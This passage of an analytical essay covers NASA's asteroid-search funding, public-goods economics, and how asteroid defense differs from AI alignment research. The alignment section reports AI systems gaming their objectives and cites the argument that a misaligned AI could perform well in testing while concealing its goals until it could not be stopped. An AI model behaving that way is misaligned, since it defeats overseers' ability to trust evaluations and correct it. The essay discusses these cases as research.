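By then the request had already done some damage. NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of its workforce, through resignations and early retirements that the administration encouraged. By mid-2026, 25 of NASA's 36 major projects had reported effects from the loss of staff.

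The White House's FY2027 request was similar, at $18.8 billion for NASA, including $3.9 billion for science. In May the House appropriations committee voted for $24.4 billion, including $6 billion for science. In November the Senate subcommittee responsible for NASA proposed $24.9 billion, including $7.43 billion for science (Smith, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 2026).

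Neither bill had become law by 24 November, according to Smith's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026). The stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December. The White House had asked for an extra $2 billion for NASA's Moon programme in the next stopgap, because it wants astronauts to land in 2028. Funding NEO Surveyor at the FY2026 level of $300 million would give it more than the $283.7 million in the House committee's bill.

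The telescope has done well in two years when the rest of NASA science was under threat. In 2022, NASA delayed it even while asking for a record science budget. The size of the overall budget mattered less than the telescope's priority within it, which probably rose as the launch approached.

### The telescope in 2026

NEO Surveyor still has little money in reserve. GAO reported in July 2026 that the project had moved $35 million from FY2026 into FY2025 to cover a shortage, partly by drawing on savings from the launch contract. Its managers were also worried about low reserves in FY2026 and FY2027. GAO attributed the low reserves largely to how NASA had divided them among fiscal years, so a project can run short in one year even when its total budget is adequate.

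The project has also had technical problems. Faults in the detector system forced engineers to replace a detector, alter cables and run more tests. The chamber where they will test the telescope in a vacuum at the temperatures of space needed extra cleaning, and some of its equipment did not cool as expected. Further trouble with the chamber could delay delivery of the instrument. Unlike the 2022 delay, these setbacks did not come from the budget, but they are harder to absorb when reserves are low.

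The project has also found that it may need three observations of an asteroid instead of two to track its orbit well enough. The telescope may then take longer to find two thirds of the asteroids, which is the mission's central requirement, or some asteroids may move out of view before it has observed them enough times. The team planned further tests by the summer of 2026 to decide what to do.

Other parts are going better. The sunshade reached BAE Systems in Colorado in May 2026, ahead of schedule, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*. NASA hired SpaceX to launch the telescope no earlier than September 2027, for about $100 million, and Universe Today reports that the current plan is to launch that month. A launch then would be nine months before the formal deadline and 15 to 19 months later than the dates NASA expected in 2021. If the telescope launches then and reaches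 its twelve-year goal, astronomers will have found 90 percent of the objects by about 2039, 19 years after the deadline in the 2005 Act.

### What happens to the budget after launch

Planetary defense funding is projected to drop to $81.0 million in FY2028, partly because operating a telescope costs much less than building one. But NASA also has no new mission planned, although scientists have suggested several. The National Academies have recommended a quick flight past a newly discovered asteroid to practise the reconnaissance that an emergency would require, and other scientists want a new mission every two years.

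The auditors found NASA's managers deadlocked over what should come next. The planetary defense office could not write a realistic long-term plan without knowing how much money to expect, and the science directorate could not justify a larger budget without a detailed plan. The office had drafted budgets up to FY2030, but they lacked the detail its managers wanted.

The Inspector General's office expects NEO Surveyor and the Rubin Observatory to increase the number of near-Earth objects detected tenfold. Other ground-based telescopes will have to observe many of these again to refine their orbits, but staff at the existing observatories did not know what role they would have or who would pay for it. At Catalina Sky Survey, one of the two main surveys, many of the small staff may soon retire, and its grants do not cover training their successors.

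The main American radar for studying asteroids is also due to be offline for two years of maintenance between 2026 and 2028. It is part of the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. Demand for the network sometimes exceeds its capacity by 40 percent. NEO Surveyor will need one of these antennas for about two hours a day to send its data to Earth, and it can store only about four days' worth. The project's managers worry that crewed flights will get priority on the network.

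NASA has promised a long-term plan for planetary defense by 31 March 2027. That may be too late to influence the President's budget request for FY2028, the first year of the projected drop, because the request is normally due in February.

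## Why one country paid for protection that every country shares

While NASA delayed NEO Surveyor, no other government launched an infrared telescope to search for asteroids instead. Economists would expect this, because when a group shares a benefit, its largest member tends to pay most of the cost while the others wait. But the theory does not easily explain why the United States spent so little on asteroids in the 2000s, when the search was a bargain, or why it spent so much in the 2020s.

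### Why the largest member pays most

The theory began with NATO. In the 1960s many observers complained that the United States carried too much of the alliance's burden. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that self-interest alone could produce this imbalance, which some had attributed to American virtue or irresponsible allies. Each ally weighs the benefit it would get from a little more defense against the cost, so the ally that values defense most has a reason to keep paying after the others have stopped.

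In their example, two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, both want asteroid telescopes. Each telescope costs $100 million, and each extra one is worth less than the last.

| Telescope | Worth to Big Atlantis ($ million) | Worth to Little Atlantis ($ million) | Worth to both ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| Second | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Third | 80 | 40 | 120 |

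If each country acted alone, Big Atlantis would buy two telescopes and Little Atlantis would buy one. If they share the results, Big Atlantis still buys two, but Little Atlantis buys none because a third telescope would be worth only $40 million to it. Little Atlantis gets a third of the benefit without paying anything.

Nobody buys the third telescope, although it is worth $120 million to the pair. Each country stops when the benefit to itself of one more unit, MBᵢ, has fallen to the cost of that unit, MC. The group as a whole would do best to continue until the benefits to all its members together have fallen to that cost:

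Each country alone: MBᵢ = MC

The group's best result: MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The model therefore predicts that the burden will be unequal and that total spending will be too low. Olson and Zeckhauser tested the first prediction with 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defense and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. Across the 14 members, the correlation between rank by size of economy and rank by share spent on defense was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Zeckhauser later pointed to the same pattern in OPEC, the oil exporters' group, where Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to cut production disproportionately to keep prices up.

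Portugal was the main exception in NATO. It had the second-smallest economy of the 14 countries but spent 7.7 percent of it on defense, a larger share than any member except the United States. Portugal was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served national purposes as well as the alliance's.

### Whether one country's effort is enough

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that contributions add up, so that a tank from one ally is as good as a tank from another. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. If x₁ to xₙ are the countries' contributions and X is the amount of protection everyone receives, the possibilities include:

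Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Weakest link: X = the smallest of the contributions

Best shot: X = the largest of the contributions

If three countries contribute 10, 4 and 1, everyone receives 15 under summation, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 10 under the best-shot rule. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gives cutting greenhouse gases as an example of a summation good. A sea wall around an island is a weakest-link good, because water comes in over the lowest stretch.

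Deflecting an asteroid is the standard example of a best-shot good. If one spacecraft pushes the asteroid clear of Earth, weaker attempts by other countries add nothing. Searching for asteroids is closer to a summation good, since each telescope adds asteroids to the shared catalogue, though telescopes will sometimes find the same ones.

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) uses asteroid deflection as an example of a global public good. He sorts such goods by how many countries have to take part, and says a country can supply those that depend on a single best effort "unilaterally or minilaterally", meaning alone or with a few partners. Asteroid deflection therefore looks like an easy case, because nobody has to persuade 190 governments to act if one capable government finds the work worthwhile for itself.

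Hirshleifer found, less encouragingly, that underprovision is worse under the best-shot rule than under ordinary summation, because a country that expects someone else to act gains nothing by helping. Underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule, because a country that shirks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that when laboratory volunteers made their decisions in turn, they behaved much as this theory predicts.

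The two views are compatible. One country may supply a best-shot good but supply too little of it, because it ignores the good's value to others. Countries may also wait for each other to pay. Suppose that a deflection mission costs 6 and is worth 10 to each of two countries. Each would pay if it were sure the other would not, but would prefer that the other paid. Cornes (2007) notes in *Weak links, good shots and other public goods games* that such situations typically have several stable outcomes, so theory alone does not determine who will pay. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) observed that neither the market nor any government was providing asteroid deflection, although it was a textbook case of a good that somebody ought to provide.

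### The test for acting alone

A country has a selfish reason to pay the whole bill if its own share of the avoided loss is larger than the whole cost. If deaths are the only loss that counts, the condition is

D × f × s × V > C

D is the expected number of deaths a year worldwide, f is the fraction of those deaths that the programme prevents, s is the country's share of the world's population, V is the value it places on preventing one death, and C is the programme's yearly cost.

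The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.1 billion people, so s is 4.2 percent. V is what US officials call the "value of a statistical life". If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used roughly this figure in recent years to judge safety rules. Setting f at 90 percent assumes that astronomers find 90 percent of the danger in time and that every deflection or evacuation works. The expected deaths are the National Research Council's estimates from before and after the 1-kilometre survey.

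| | Before the survey | After the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year, worldwide | 1,000 | 91 |
| Deaths prevented a year | 900 | 82 |
| American deaths prevented a year | 38 | 3.4 |
| Value to the United States | $490 million | $45 million |
| Yearly budget | $3 million to $5 million | $296.7 million (FY2024) |

The 1-kilometre survey was worth funding even counting only its benefit to Americans. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the survey cost at most about $10 million a year in today's money, and its benefit to Americans was about 50 times that. Nobody had tested a way to deflect an asteroid at the time, but the survey would have been worth the money even if deflection had only a one-in-ten chance of working.

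The FY2024 budget fails the same test, because the United States spent more than six times what the remaining risk to its own citizens would justify. Even that calculation overstates the risk, because it uses the National Research Council's estimate of 91 deaths a year, and astronomers have found many more asteroids since then.

Comparing single years somewhat understates the value of NEO Surveyor, since the country pays for the telescope once and can use its catalogue for decades. If the telescope raises the share of asteroids found from 45 to 90 percent, it will find about 82 percent of those still undiscovered. That would be worth at most about $41 million a year to the United States, and the telescope's $1.6 billion would take 39 years to pay back, before interest. Orbit predictions reach about a century ahead, so the telescope is closer to breaking even than the FY2024 budget suggests,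 though it is not as good value as the first survey.

When NASA's experts first proposed a search for 140-metre asteroids in 2003, they estimated that it would cut expected casualties worldwide by about 270 a year. The American share of that reduction is worth $147 million a year at today's values. The most expensive design would have cost about $20 million a year, or perhaps $35 million in today's money, so the benefit to Americans alone was about four times the cost. Congress made the search a legal goal in 2005, but NASA still spent less than $4 million a year on it.

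The United States mostly declined to pay for planetary defense when doing so was clearly in its interest, then paid generously after the case for spending had become much weaker. A country that would gain from acting alone can do so, but this record gives little reason to expect that it will.

Size also does not single out the United States as clearly as the NATO story implies. The European Union has about 450 million people, a third more than the United States, so by this measure it has a larger stake if it values lives equally. But each European government decides for itself how much to give the European Space Agency (ESA), and Germany, with about 1 percent of the world's people, has much less reason to pay for a whole telescope than the United States does. In the alliance model, Europe therefore counts as many small members like Little Atlantis, not as one large member.

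### Foreign lives, property and extinction

The FY2024 budget looks far better if the United States counts people in other countries.

| Whose deaths count | Yearly benefit | Compared with the FY2024 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $45 million | 15 percent |
| Everyone, with a foreign death at a quarter of the American value | $300 million | About equal |
| Everyone equally | $1,065 million | 3.6 times |

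A government that valued a foreign life at a quarter of an American one would therefore find the budget about right. Official documents do not settle how much foreign lives count. The 2005 Act justifies the work by the welfare and security of the United States, while the NASA Office of Inspector General describes it as an effort to protect all nations.

Concern for foreigners cannot explain the history, though. If foreign lives had counted as much as American ones in 2003, the proposed search would have been worth $3.5 billion a year, about 100 times its cost. The more the United States cared about foreigners, the harder it is to explain why it left that search unfunded for years.

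Property matters more to the United States than its share of the world's population implies, because it produces about a quarter of the world's output. But the FY2024 budget exceeded the value of the American lives by about $252 million, and property alone cannot close that gap. Asteroid damage would have to average about $1.1 billion a year worldwide to do so. If all of it came from impacts of 140-metre objects, which happen about once in 20,000 years, each impact would have to cause about $22 trillion in damage. If the three quarters of impacts that strike ocean or empty land destroyed little, each of the others would have to cause about $90 trillion, nearly as much as the world produces in a year.

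Counting the risk of extinction could close the gap, at least on paper. Matheny estimates an expected loss of 10 million years of life per century, or 100,000 a year. At the $100,000 per year of life that health programmes commonly accept, the American share is worth $420 million a year, more than the FY2024 budget. But most of the remaining danger of extinction comes from comets, which the current programme can do little about, so the argument supports spending on planetary defense in general much better than it supports what NASA has bought.

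### What else the money buys

A country might also overpay for a shared good because the spending brings it benefits that its allies do not share, as Portugal's war in Angola suggests. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that such benefits encourage each country to spend more on its military. They concluded, paradoxically, that an alliance whose members distrust one another may field larger forces, because each member also arms against its allies.

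Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984), made this the centre of a more general model. In their account, one purchase produces two things at once, a benefit for everybody and a private benefit for the buyer. Economists call these joint products. If P is the private benefit, the test for acting alone becomes

D × f × s × V + P > C

For FY2024, P would have to be at least $252 million if only American deaths counted. Several benefits could contribute to P. NEO Surveyor will produce some science, building it employs engineers in several states, and a successful mission brings prestige. The search was also once expected to find destinations for astronauts. The Inspector General's office suggested that the close approach of Apophis in 2029 could be "a goodwill branding benchmark" for NASA.

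Wages are a cost to taxpayers, and the country gains little from the jobs if the engineers would otherwise have found similar work. But the laboratory that employs them and the legislators who represent it do gain. P is therefore better read as the benefit to people with influence over the budget than as a benefit to the nation. Joint products are a good explanation for the spending, but they give little reason to think the money was well spent.

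The budget record fits this account better than the pure public good account. First, spending rose when asteroids became useful to human spaceflight, and again when a Maryland laboratory needed a new mission, not when the danger was greatest or the search was cheapest. Second, DART's budget grew in FY2017 and FY2018 while spending on the rest of the programme fell. A country that wanted only to reduce the risk would have funded the search first, since nobody can deflect an undiscovered asteroid.

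Joint products alone do not explain why NASA built a spacecraft to look for dangerous asteroids, since almost any spacecraft brings jobs, science and prestige. NEO Surveyor's forerunner lost to missions with more scientific promise. NASA took it up anyway because it would protect people, and designed it around the 140-metre target. The kind of mission NASA funded depended on the shared benefit of protection, though the private benefits had much more to do with when the money came.

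The theory of large members is also needed to explain why the United States paid, because any country with a space industry, such as Germany, could have gained the private benefits of jobs and prestige. A $1.6 billion telescope was a small item for NASA, which spends about $25 billion a year, but would have been a very large one for most other agencies.

### What other countries pay

In the two-country example, Little Atlantis contributes nothing. Other countries do contribute to planetary defense, though mostly to tests rather than to the search.

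The largest contribution is Hera, the ESA spacecraft sent to inspect the asteroid that DART hit. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that Germany provided about €130 million, about 37 percent of the funding. That implies a total of about €350 million, close to what the United States spent on DART.

Hera reached Didymos and Dimorphos in November 2026, a little over two years after launch (Nieuws.nl, *Europese sonde Hera aangekomen bij asteroïde Didymos*). Late that month it was 25 to 30 kilometres from the pair, according to IT-Online. It was due to approach to about 13 kilometres in December and release two shoebox-sized satellites in January 2027, one of which will use radar to study an asteroid's interior (ETV Bharat, *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft*, 2026).

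Companies and institutes in 17 European countries worked on Hera, which also had joint products. According to the encyclopedia article *Hera (space mission)*, the €129.4 million contract for the spacecraft went to a group of companies led by OHB, a German firm. The contract was worth almost exactly what Germany contributed, though some of the money went to firms in other countries. ESA generally gives each member country contracts roughly in proportion to what it pays, so a government that contributes to shared protection knows that much of its money will be spent in its own country.

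Japan's space agency, JAXA, supplied Hera's heat-sensing camera. It is also working with ESA on Ramses, a mission to watch Apophis as it passes Earth in April 2029 (Flash.gr's *Αποστολή Hera*).

China plans a deflection test of its own. *China plans to hit an asteroid with a Mach 26 projectile* (Ling, 2026) reports that a team led by Li Mingtao, chief scientist for planetary defense at the China National Space Administration, has proposed hitting a small asteroid at more than 9 kilometres a second in 2029 or 2030. DART hit its target, Dimorphos, at 6.1 kilometres a second. The candidate for the Chinese test, 2015 XF261, is about 30 metres across and orbits the Sun by itself, so the impact would directly change its path relative to Earth. Trends der Zukunft's *Planetare Verteidigung* reports that in simulations, the impact of a 580-kilogram spacecraft, about as heavy as DART, moved the asteroid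 hundreds to thousands of kilometres within a year. The shift is so large because the asteroid is light, with less than a hundredth of the mass of Dimorphos if the two are equally dense.

The plan is less firm than some headlines suggest. Li's team first proposed a 2027 demonstration, then moved to the later dates, and the target could change. The mission was still at the study stage in August 2026, according to *China has detailed a plan for its first asteroid-deflection test* (Brown, 2026).

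The United Nations endorsed the creation of two international bodies in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and space agencies so they can pool their measurements and issue a common warning. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings space agencies together to plan how they might deflect a threatening object. These bodies reduce the risk that countries will duplicate or contradict one another's work, but neither has its own telescopes or spacecraft, so both depend on what national agencies choose to fund.

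American spending seems to have encouraged European work on asteroid deflection. The idea began in Europe in 2002, when the Italian mathematician Andrea Milani outlined a mission called Don Quijote, in which one spacecraft would hit an asteroid and another would measure the result. The concept then became international, and NASA took on the impactor, according to ESA's *Hera team congratulates NASA asteroid impactors* (2022). ESA's first design for the observer, AIM, never flew. Its member states approved a replacement, Hera, in November 2019, when Congress had already put more than $150 million into DART. Hera's inspection of the crater was worth much more once the United States had paid to make one. The alliance model, in which one country cuts back as another spends more, assumes that both are buying the same thing, but DART and Hera were complementary parts of one experiment.

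DART's influence on China is harder to judge. Chinese researchers present their test as more realistic than NASA's, and a government that wants to look capable in space has an obvious standard to beat. But China's interest in planetary defense predates DART's success. In a 2021 policy paper, the government said it would study plans for a defense system against near-Earth objects (Sun, 2026, *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense*).

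Free-riding is most plausible in the search for asteroids. The 1992 plan was based on other countries paying at least half the cost, but American money paid for most of the discoveries. Yet other governments also spent little in the years when NASA spent less than $4 million, so the later American increase cannot be the original reason for their low spending. At most, it gave them less reason to start spending more. Their share may grow, because China announced a coordinated network of ground and space telescopes in June 2026.

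### When a push moves the impact point

A deflection that is too weak moves the impact somewhere else instead of preventing it. The best-shot model leaves out this case because it assumes that a deflection either works for everybody or changes nothing. In the 2024 exercise, the possible impact points formed a long strip, mainly because astronomers did not know exactly when the asteroid would cross Earth's path. A spacecraft changes that arrival time, so it moves the impact point along the same kind of strip until the asteroid misses Earth.

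Over ten years, a DART-sized push would move an asteroid of Dimorphos's mass less than half the distance it might need to miss Earth. Ignoring Earth's gravity, the impact point would move about 2,600 kilometres along the ground, slightly more than the distance from Paris to Moscow. Planners would send several spacecraft, but one might fail. They might also misjudge the asteroid. A mission that counted on a momentum enhancement factor of 3.61 and got 2.13 would deliver 59 percent of the intended push.

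The test for acting alone leaves out the risk of being blamed. If a country's spacecraft shifts an asteroid's impact to a city in another country, the survivors will hold that country responsible for what would otherwise have been a natural disaster elsewhere. A government might reasonably hesitate to launch even when the mission would probably succeed and it could afford to pay for it.

Countries would also disagree about which way to push the asteroid. Speeding it up would move the impact point towards one end of the strip and slowing it down would move it towards the other, so people at each end would have good reason to prefer the push that moved it away from them. If two countries pushed in opposite directions, their efforts would partly cancel. If they pushed in the same direction, the effects would add up, so two missions that were each too weak alone could succeed together.

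Deflection under these conditions depends on agreement as well as capability. Barrett treats mutual restraint and coordination as separate problems from single best efforts, and so does the table of public goods by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI. Restraint means countries refrain from doing something, and coordination means they do the same thing. Deflecting an asteroid that threatens a disputed strip would require both, because governments would have to agree on which way to push it and then leave the pushing to the agreed missions.

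Discovering an asteroid also changes which countries have a reason to pay. Before discovery, nobody knows where the next impact will be, so every country has a stake in the search. Once astronomers can predict the location, a regional impact threatens only some countries. DART cost $324.5 million, so if a life is valued at $13 million, a mission at that price would be worthwhile for the United States if it were certain to save 25 Americans. If the predicted impact point were in central Africa, the United States would have no reason to act by the same calculation, and the countries in danger have no spacecraft to send. They would depend on American goodwill or on the prestige the United States might gain from a rescue.

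Most of these quarrels would not arise over an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe, because everyone would suffer wherever it landed. Defense against such an asteroid fits the best-shot model well, but asteroids of that size are also the hardest to move.

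## How the asteroid problem differs from the AI alignment problem

A government that pays for alignment research shares the benefit with the rest of the world, as it does when it deflects an asteroid. The two problems differ in most other ways, and six of the differences affect how readily a legislature will pay.

| | Asteroids | AI | Effect on public funding for alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
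| Risk estimates | From orbits and craters | From contested judgement | Harder |
| Measure of progress | Share of objects found | None that researchers agree on | Harder |
| Source of the danger | Nature | Companies that profit from AI and fund some of the research | Mixed |
| Supply | One capable country can be enough | Every leading developer has to use the methods | Harder |
| Time | Similar risk every year | Possibly one dangerous period, years or decades away | More urgent, but harder to fund in time |
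| Misuse | Deflection could aim an asteroid at Earth | Alignment methods could speed up AI | Easier to fund, but less certain to reduce the danger |

### Estimating the risk

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent and colleagues) simulated the paths of 5 million asteroids over 150 years. Three hit Earth, so each asteroid had about a 4 in a billion chance of hitting Earth per year. Multiplying by an estimated 22,800 real objects of 140 metres or larger gives about one impact every 11,000 years. Three hits is a small sample. Two would have given about one impact every 16,000 years, and four would have given about one every 8,000.

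The paper also lists other researchers' estimates since 1941, which range from one impact in 2,000 years to one in 100,000 years. Two of the most recent are one in 25,000 years. Astronomers can narrow this range by observing more asteroids.

There are no past global catastrophes caused by AI to count, so estimates of the risk depend on judgement. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use a figure of 10 percent over the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord, who multiplied a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by a 20 percent chance that it would lead to catastrophe.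 Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates more speculative than those for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and note that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes to the questions.

Expert disagreement about the size of AI risk makes public funding harder to justify. If one expert puts the risk at 10 percent and another at one in 10,000, a budget official has no accepted way to choose between them. But reliable estimates did not bring in money for asteroids either. NASA had a detailed estimate of the asteroid risk in 2003 and still spent less than $4 million a year on the search until FY2010.

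### Measuring progress

Astronomers disagree about survey completeness too. The three studies that Nugent and colleagues compare estimate it at 38, 47 and 55 percent. But everyone agrees on how to define it, and a higher figure always means less danger from undiscovered asteroids. Congress could therefore write a target into law, and auditors could show that NASA had missed it.

Unlike planetary defense, alignment research has no agreed measure of progress. The share of tests in which an AI system does what its developers intended is an imperfect measure, because a system can pass for the wrong reason. Shulman and Thornley describe a system trained on a video game that it won by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each stage. When researchers moved the coin, the system still headed for the right-hand end. Every earlier test had looked like a success because the coin had always been at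 that end.

A more capable system might also behave well because it was being tested. Shulman and Thornley argue that an AI with the wrong goal could have reason to perform well in training and conceal that goal until humans could no longer stop it. A rising test score could then mean either that the system was better aligned or that it was better at hiding its aims. Astronomers do not face this problem, because observing an asteroid does not change its course. Interpretability research, which examines how neural networks work internally, may eventually provide a better check on an AI's goals.

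Without a way to measure alignment, a legislature cannot sensibly require 90 percent alignment by a certain date. It could set targets for published papers or passed tests instead, but researchers could meet those targets without making AI any safer.

### Companies that create the danger

Asteroids are natural, so governments have no one to tax or regulate for the risk, and no industry profits from it. AI developers cause much of the risk from AI but would bear only a small part of the harm from a global disaster. Jones concludes that without government intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient.

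In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones compared AI developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. A company may reason that its rivals will carry on even if it slows down, and that it is probably more careful than they are. Jones suggested taxing GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run AI systems, to pay for safety research. The tax would raise more as AI development grew. Planetary defense has no similar source of income, so it has to compete for general tax revenue.

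AI developers also fund some alignment research. OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, have published cases of AI systems earning high scores in ways their designers did not intend. The companies have a commercial reason to do this work, since customers want systems that follow instructions.

This private funding could make public money harder to obtain. A legislator can reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay to fix a problem that profitable companies are causing, and a public grant might pay for work a company would have done anyway. NASA rarely faced these objections, because hardly anyone else was paying to search for asteroids. The case for public money is stronger when research helps everyone but gives no single company an advantage, such as independent checks that might delay a product.

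### Why one good method may not be enough

A published alignment method can work like a best-shot good, since every developer can use one team's discovery. But the method protects people only when developers use it, and its adoption is closer to a weakest-link good. If an AI system were capable of causing a global catastrophe, one developer's failure to align it could harm everybody.

A spacecraft that deflects an asteroid protects every country, and none of them has to do anything more. With AI, every developer of a dangerous system has to apply the alignment method properly. If ten developers each have a 95 percent chance of doing so, and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is only 60 percent. Raising each developer's chance to 99 percent raises the combined chance to 90 percent.

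Hirshleifer found that countries have less reason to shirk on weakest-link goods, but this will hold for AI developers only if they believe in the danger. Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system.

In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's work, the economist Chevalier (2025) warns that other countries may free-ride on alignment research that rich countries fund. This may leave the research underfunded, but once a method exists, adopting it is useful for everyone. She worries more about the United States restricting its own AI developers, because other countries might then take greater risks to gain an economic advantage.

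A government can fund AI alignment research, but full protection also depends on developers applying the results. Funding methods that are cheap and easy to apply makes this more likely, but a sceptical legislator could still object that the money is wasted if a foreign developer ignores them. This objection is weaker against planetary defense.

### What twenty years of delay costs

NASA is likely to reach the 2005 Act's 90 percent target about 20 years after the 2020 deadline, since NEO Surveyor has yet to launch and the NASA Office of Inspector General expects it to need 10 to 12 years. The delay is responsible for only part of the impact risk over those 20 years, because some asteroids would have remained undiscovered even if NASA had met the deadline. In 2020 the share found was roughly 50 percentage points below the target. The gap is closing slowly now and should close faster once NEO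 Surveyor is operating. It averages about 30 points over the 20 years, so the delay accounts for about 30 percent of the total impact risk in that period.

| Estimated frequency of impacts | Chance of an impact in 20 years | Extra chance of an unforeseen impact because of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| One in 30,000 years | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One in 25,000 years | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 4,200 |
| One in 11,000 years | 1 in 550 | 1 in 1,800 |

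*Planetary Defence*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, gives the lowest frequency, and Nugent and colleagues give the highest. About three quarters of impacts would strike the ocean or empty land, so the chance that the delay leads to deaths is between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 20,000. NASA missed its deadline badly, but the delay will probably cause no harm.

A similar delay in alignment research could matter much more. Jones treats AI as a one-time danger that humanity either survives or does not, over a period that could last 5 to 20 years. An asteroid catalogue finished late still protects people every year after that, but alignment research finished after dangerous systems have been built may be of little use.

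Forecasters disagree widely about when those systems will arrive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

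*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, expected it in 2047. The institute used a demanding definition, requiring AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of the gap between fast and slow forecasts therefore comes from different definitions.

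A 20-year delay starting in 2026 would end in 2046. If Clark's or Metaculus's dates are right, the research would come far too late. Under the slower forecasts, it would finish just before the median date, but the technology would have an even chance of arriving before that date, assuming it arrives this century at all.

Jones assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI with no spending on safety, which the best programme in his model would cut to 0.67 percent. Spending nothing therefore adds about a 1 in 300 chance of human extinction, while the asteroid delay adds at most about a 1 in 1,800 chance of an unforeseen impact that would devastate one region. This comparison is rough, and the AI figure is only as reliable as the assumed 1 percent, but the expected harm from waiting would be greater for AI even if the true risk were somewhat lower.

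Budgets move too slowly for governments to rely on acting once a danger is close, even though officials ought to take a danger more seriously when they might see the harm while still in office. The first large budget request for the asteroid search came five years after the 2005 Act, and the search's main telescope will launch more than 20 years after the Act.

### Turning protection into a danger

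The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro thought that preparing to deflect asteroids might be more dangerous than leaving them alone. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), they argued that any method of pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. They put the odds against discovering a globally dangerous asteroid on course for Earth in the twenty-first century at about 5,000 to 1, and they thought misuse by a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless technician was more likely.

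Sagan and Ostro were mainly concerned with nuclear explosives. About 100 asteroids as large as 1 kilometre were known at the time, and roughly one of those a century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought there were about 2,000 in all. A survey that found nearly all of them would also make misuse easier, because an attacker might then need only a few years to identify a suitable asteroid and redirect it.

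Even so, Sagan and Ostro supported the search. They wanted governments to wait until astronomers found a real threat before developing ways to deflect it, because they expected decades of warning. Congress later favoured DART over the search, which was nearly the reverse of what they wanted.

The main reply to the worry that countries could use deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth is that asteroids make poor weapons. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argues in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that they are slow, easy to see and usable only once, and that they could kill the attacker's own people. Missing Earth is easier than hitting it, so another country could push the asteroid off course again. A state able to redirect a large asteroid could also build other weapons of mass destruction for less.

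The essay cites a RAND study that found one part of the idea more practical, because an attacker willing to wait a month or two could find small asteroids with the explosive power of nuclear weapons. But the asteroids would take months to arrive, and RAND thought countries with nuclear weapons would have little use for them. The essay concedes that military reasoning is not always a safeguard, because the Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military value. An appendix, which also appears in *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, concludes that terrorists who hacked a deflection mission's controls would be unlikely to succeed, since a mission that can push an asteroid away cannot necessarily aim it at a target.

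DART gives another reason to doubt the danger from kinetic impactors. A push like DART's moves an asteroid of Dimorphos's mass about 2,560 kilometres in ten years, so an attacker could use it only on an asteroid already due to pass within that distance of Earth's surface. Asteroids of that size hit Earth about once in 11,000 years even by the highest recent estimate, and, ignoring Earth's gravity, they pass that close without hitting no more often. Sagan and Ostro's concern is much stronger for nuclear deflection.

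Some critics similarly worry that alignment research may speed up the development of dangerous AI. A system that reliably follows instructions is safer in some ways, but it is also more useful and profitable, and the profits can pay for more powerful systems. For example, alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. This method became a standard way of making chatbots into good products.

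The replies to Sagan and Ostro offer little reassurance about AI. Ordinary competition between companies is enough to make alignment research speed up AI, even if nobody wants a disaster. Developers can copy a method quickly and use it in every new system. Waiting for a clear threat is also riskier with AI, because it has no equivalent to the orbit calculations that can give decades of warning about an asteroid.

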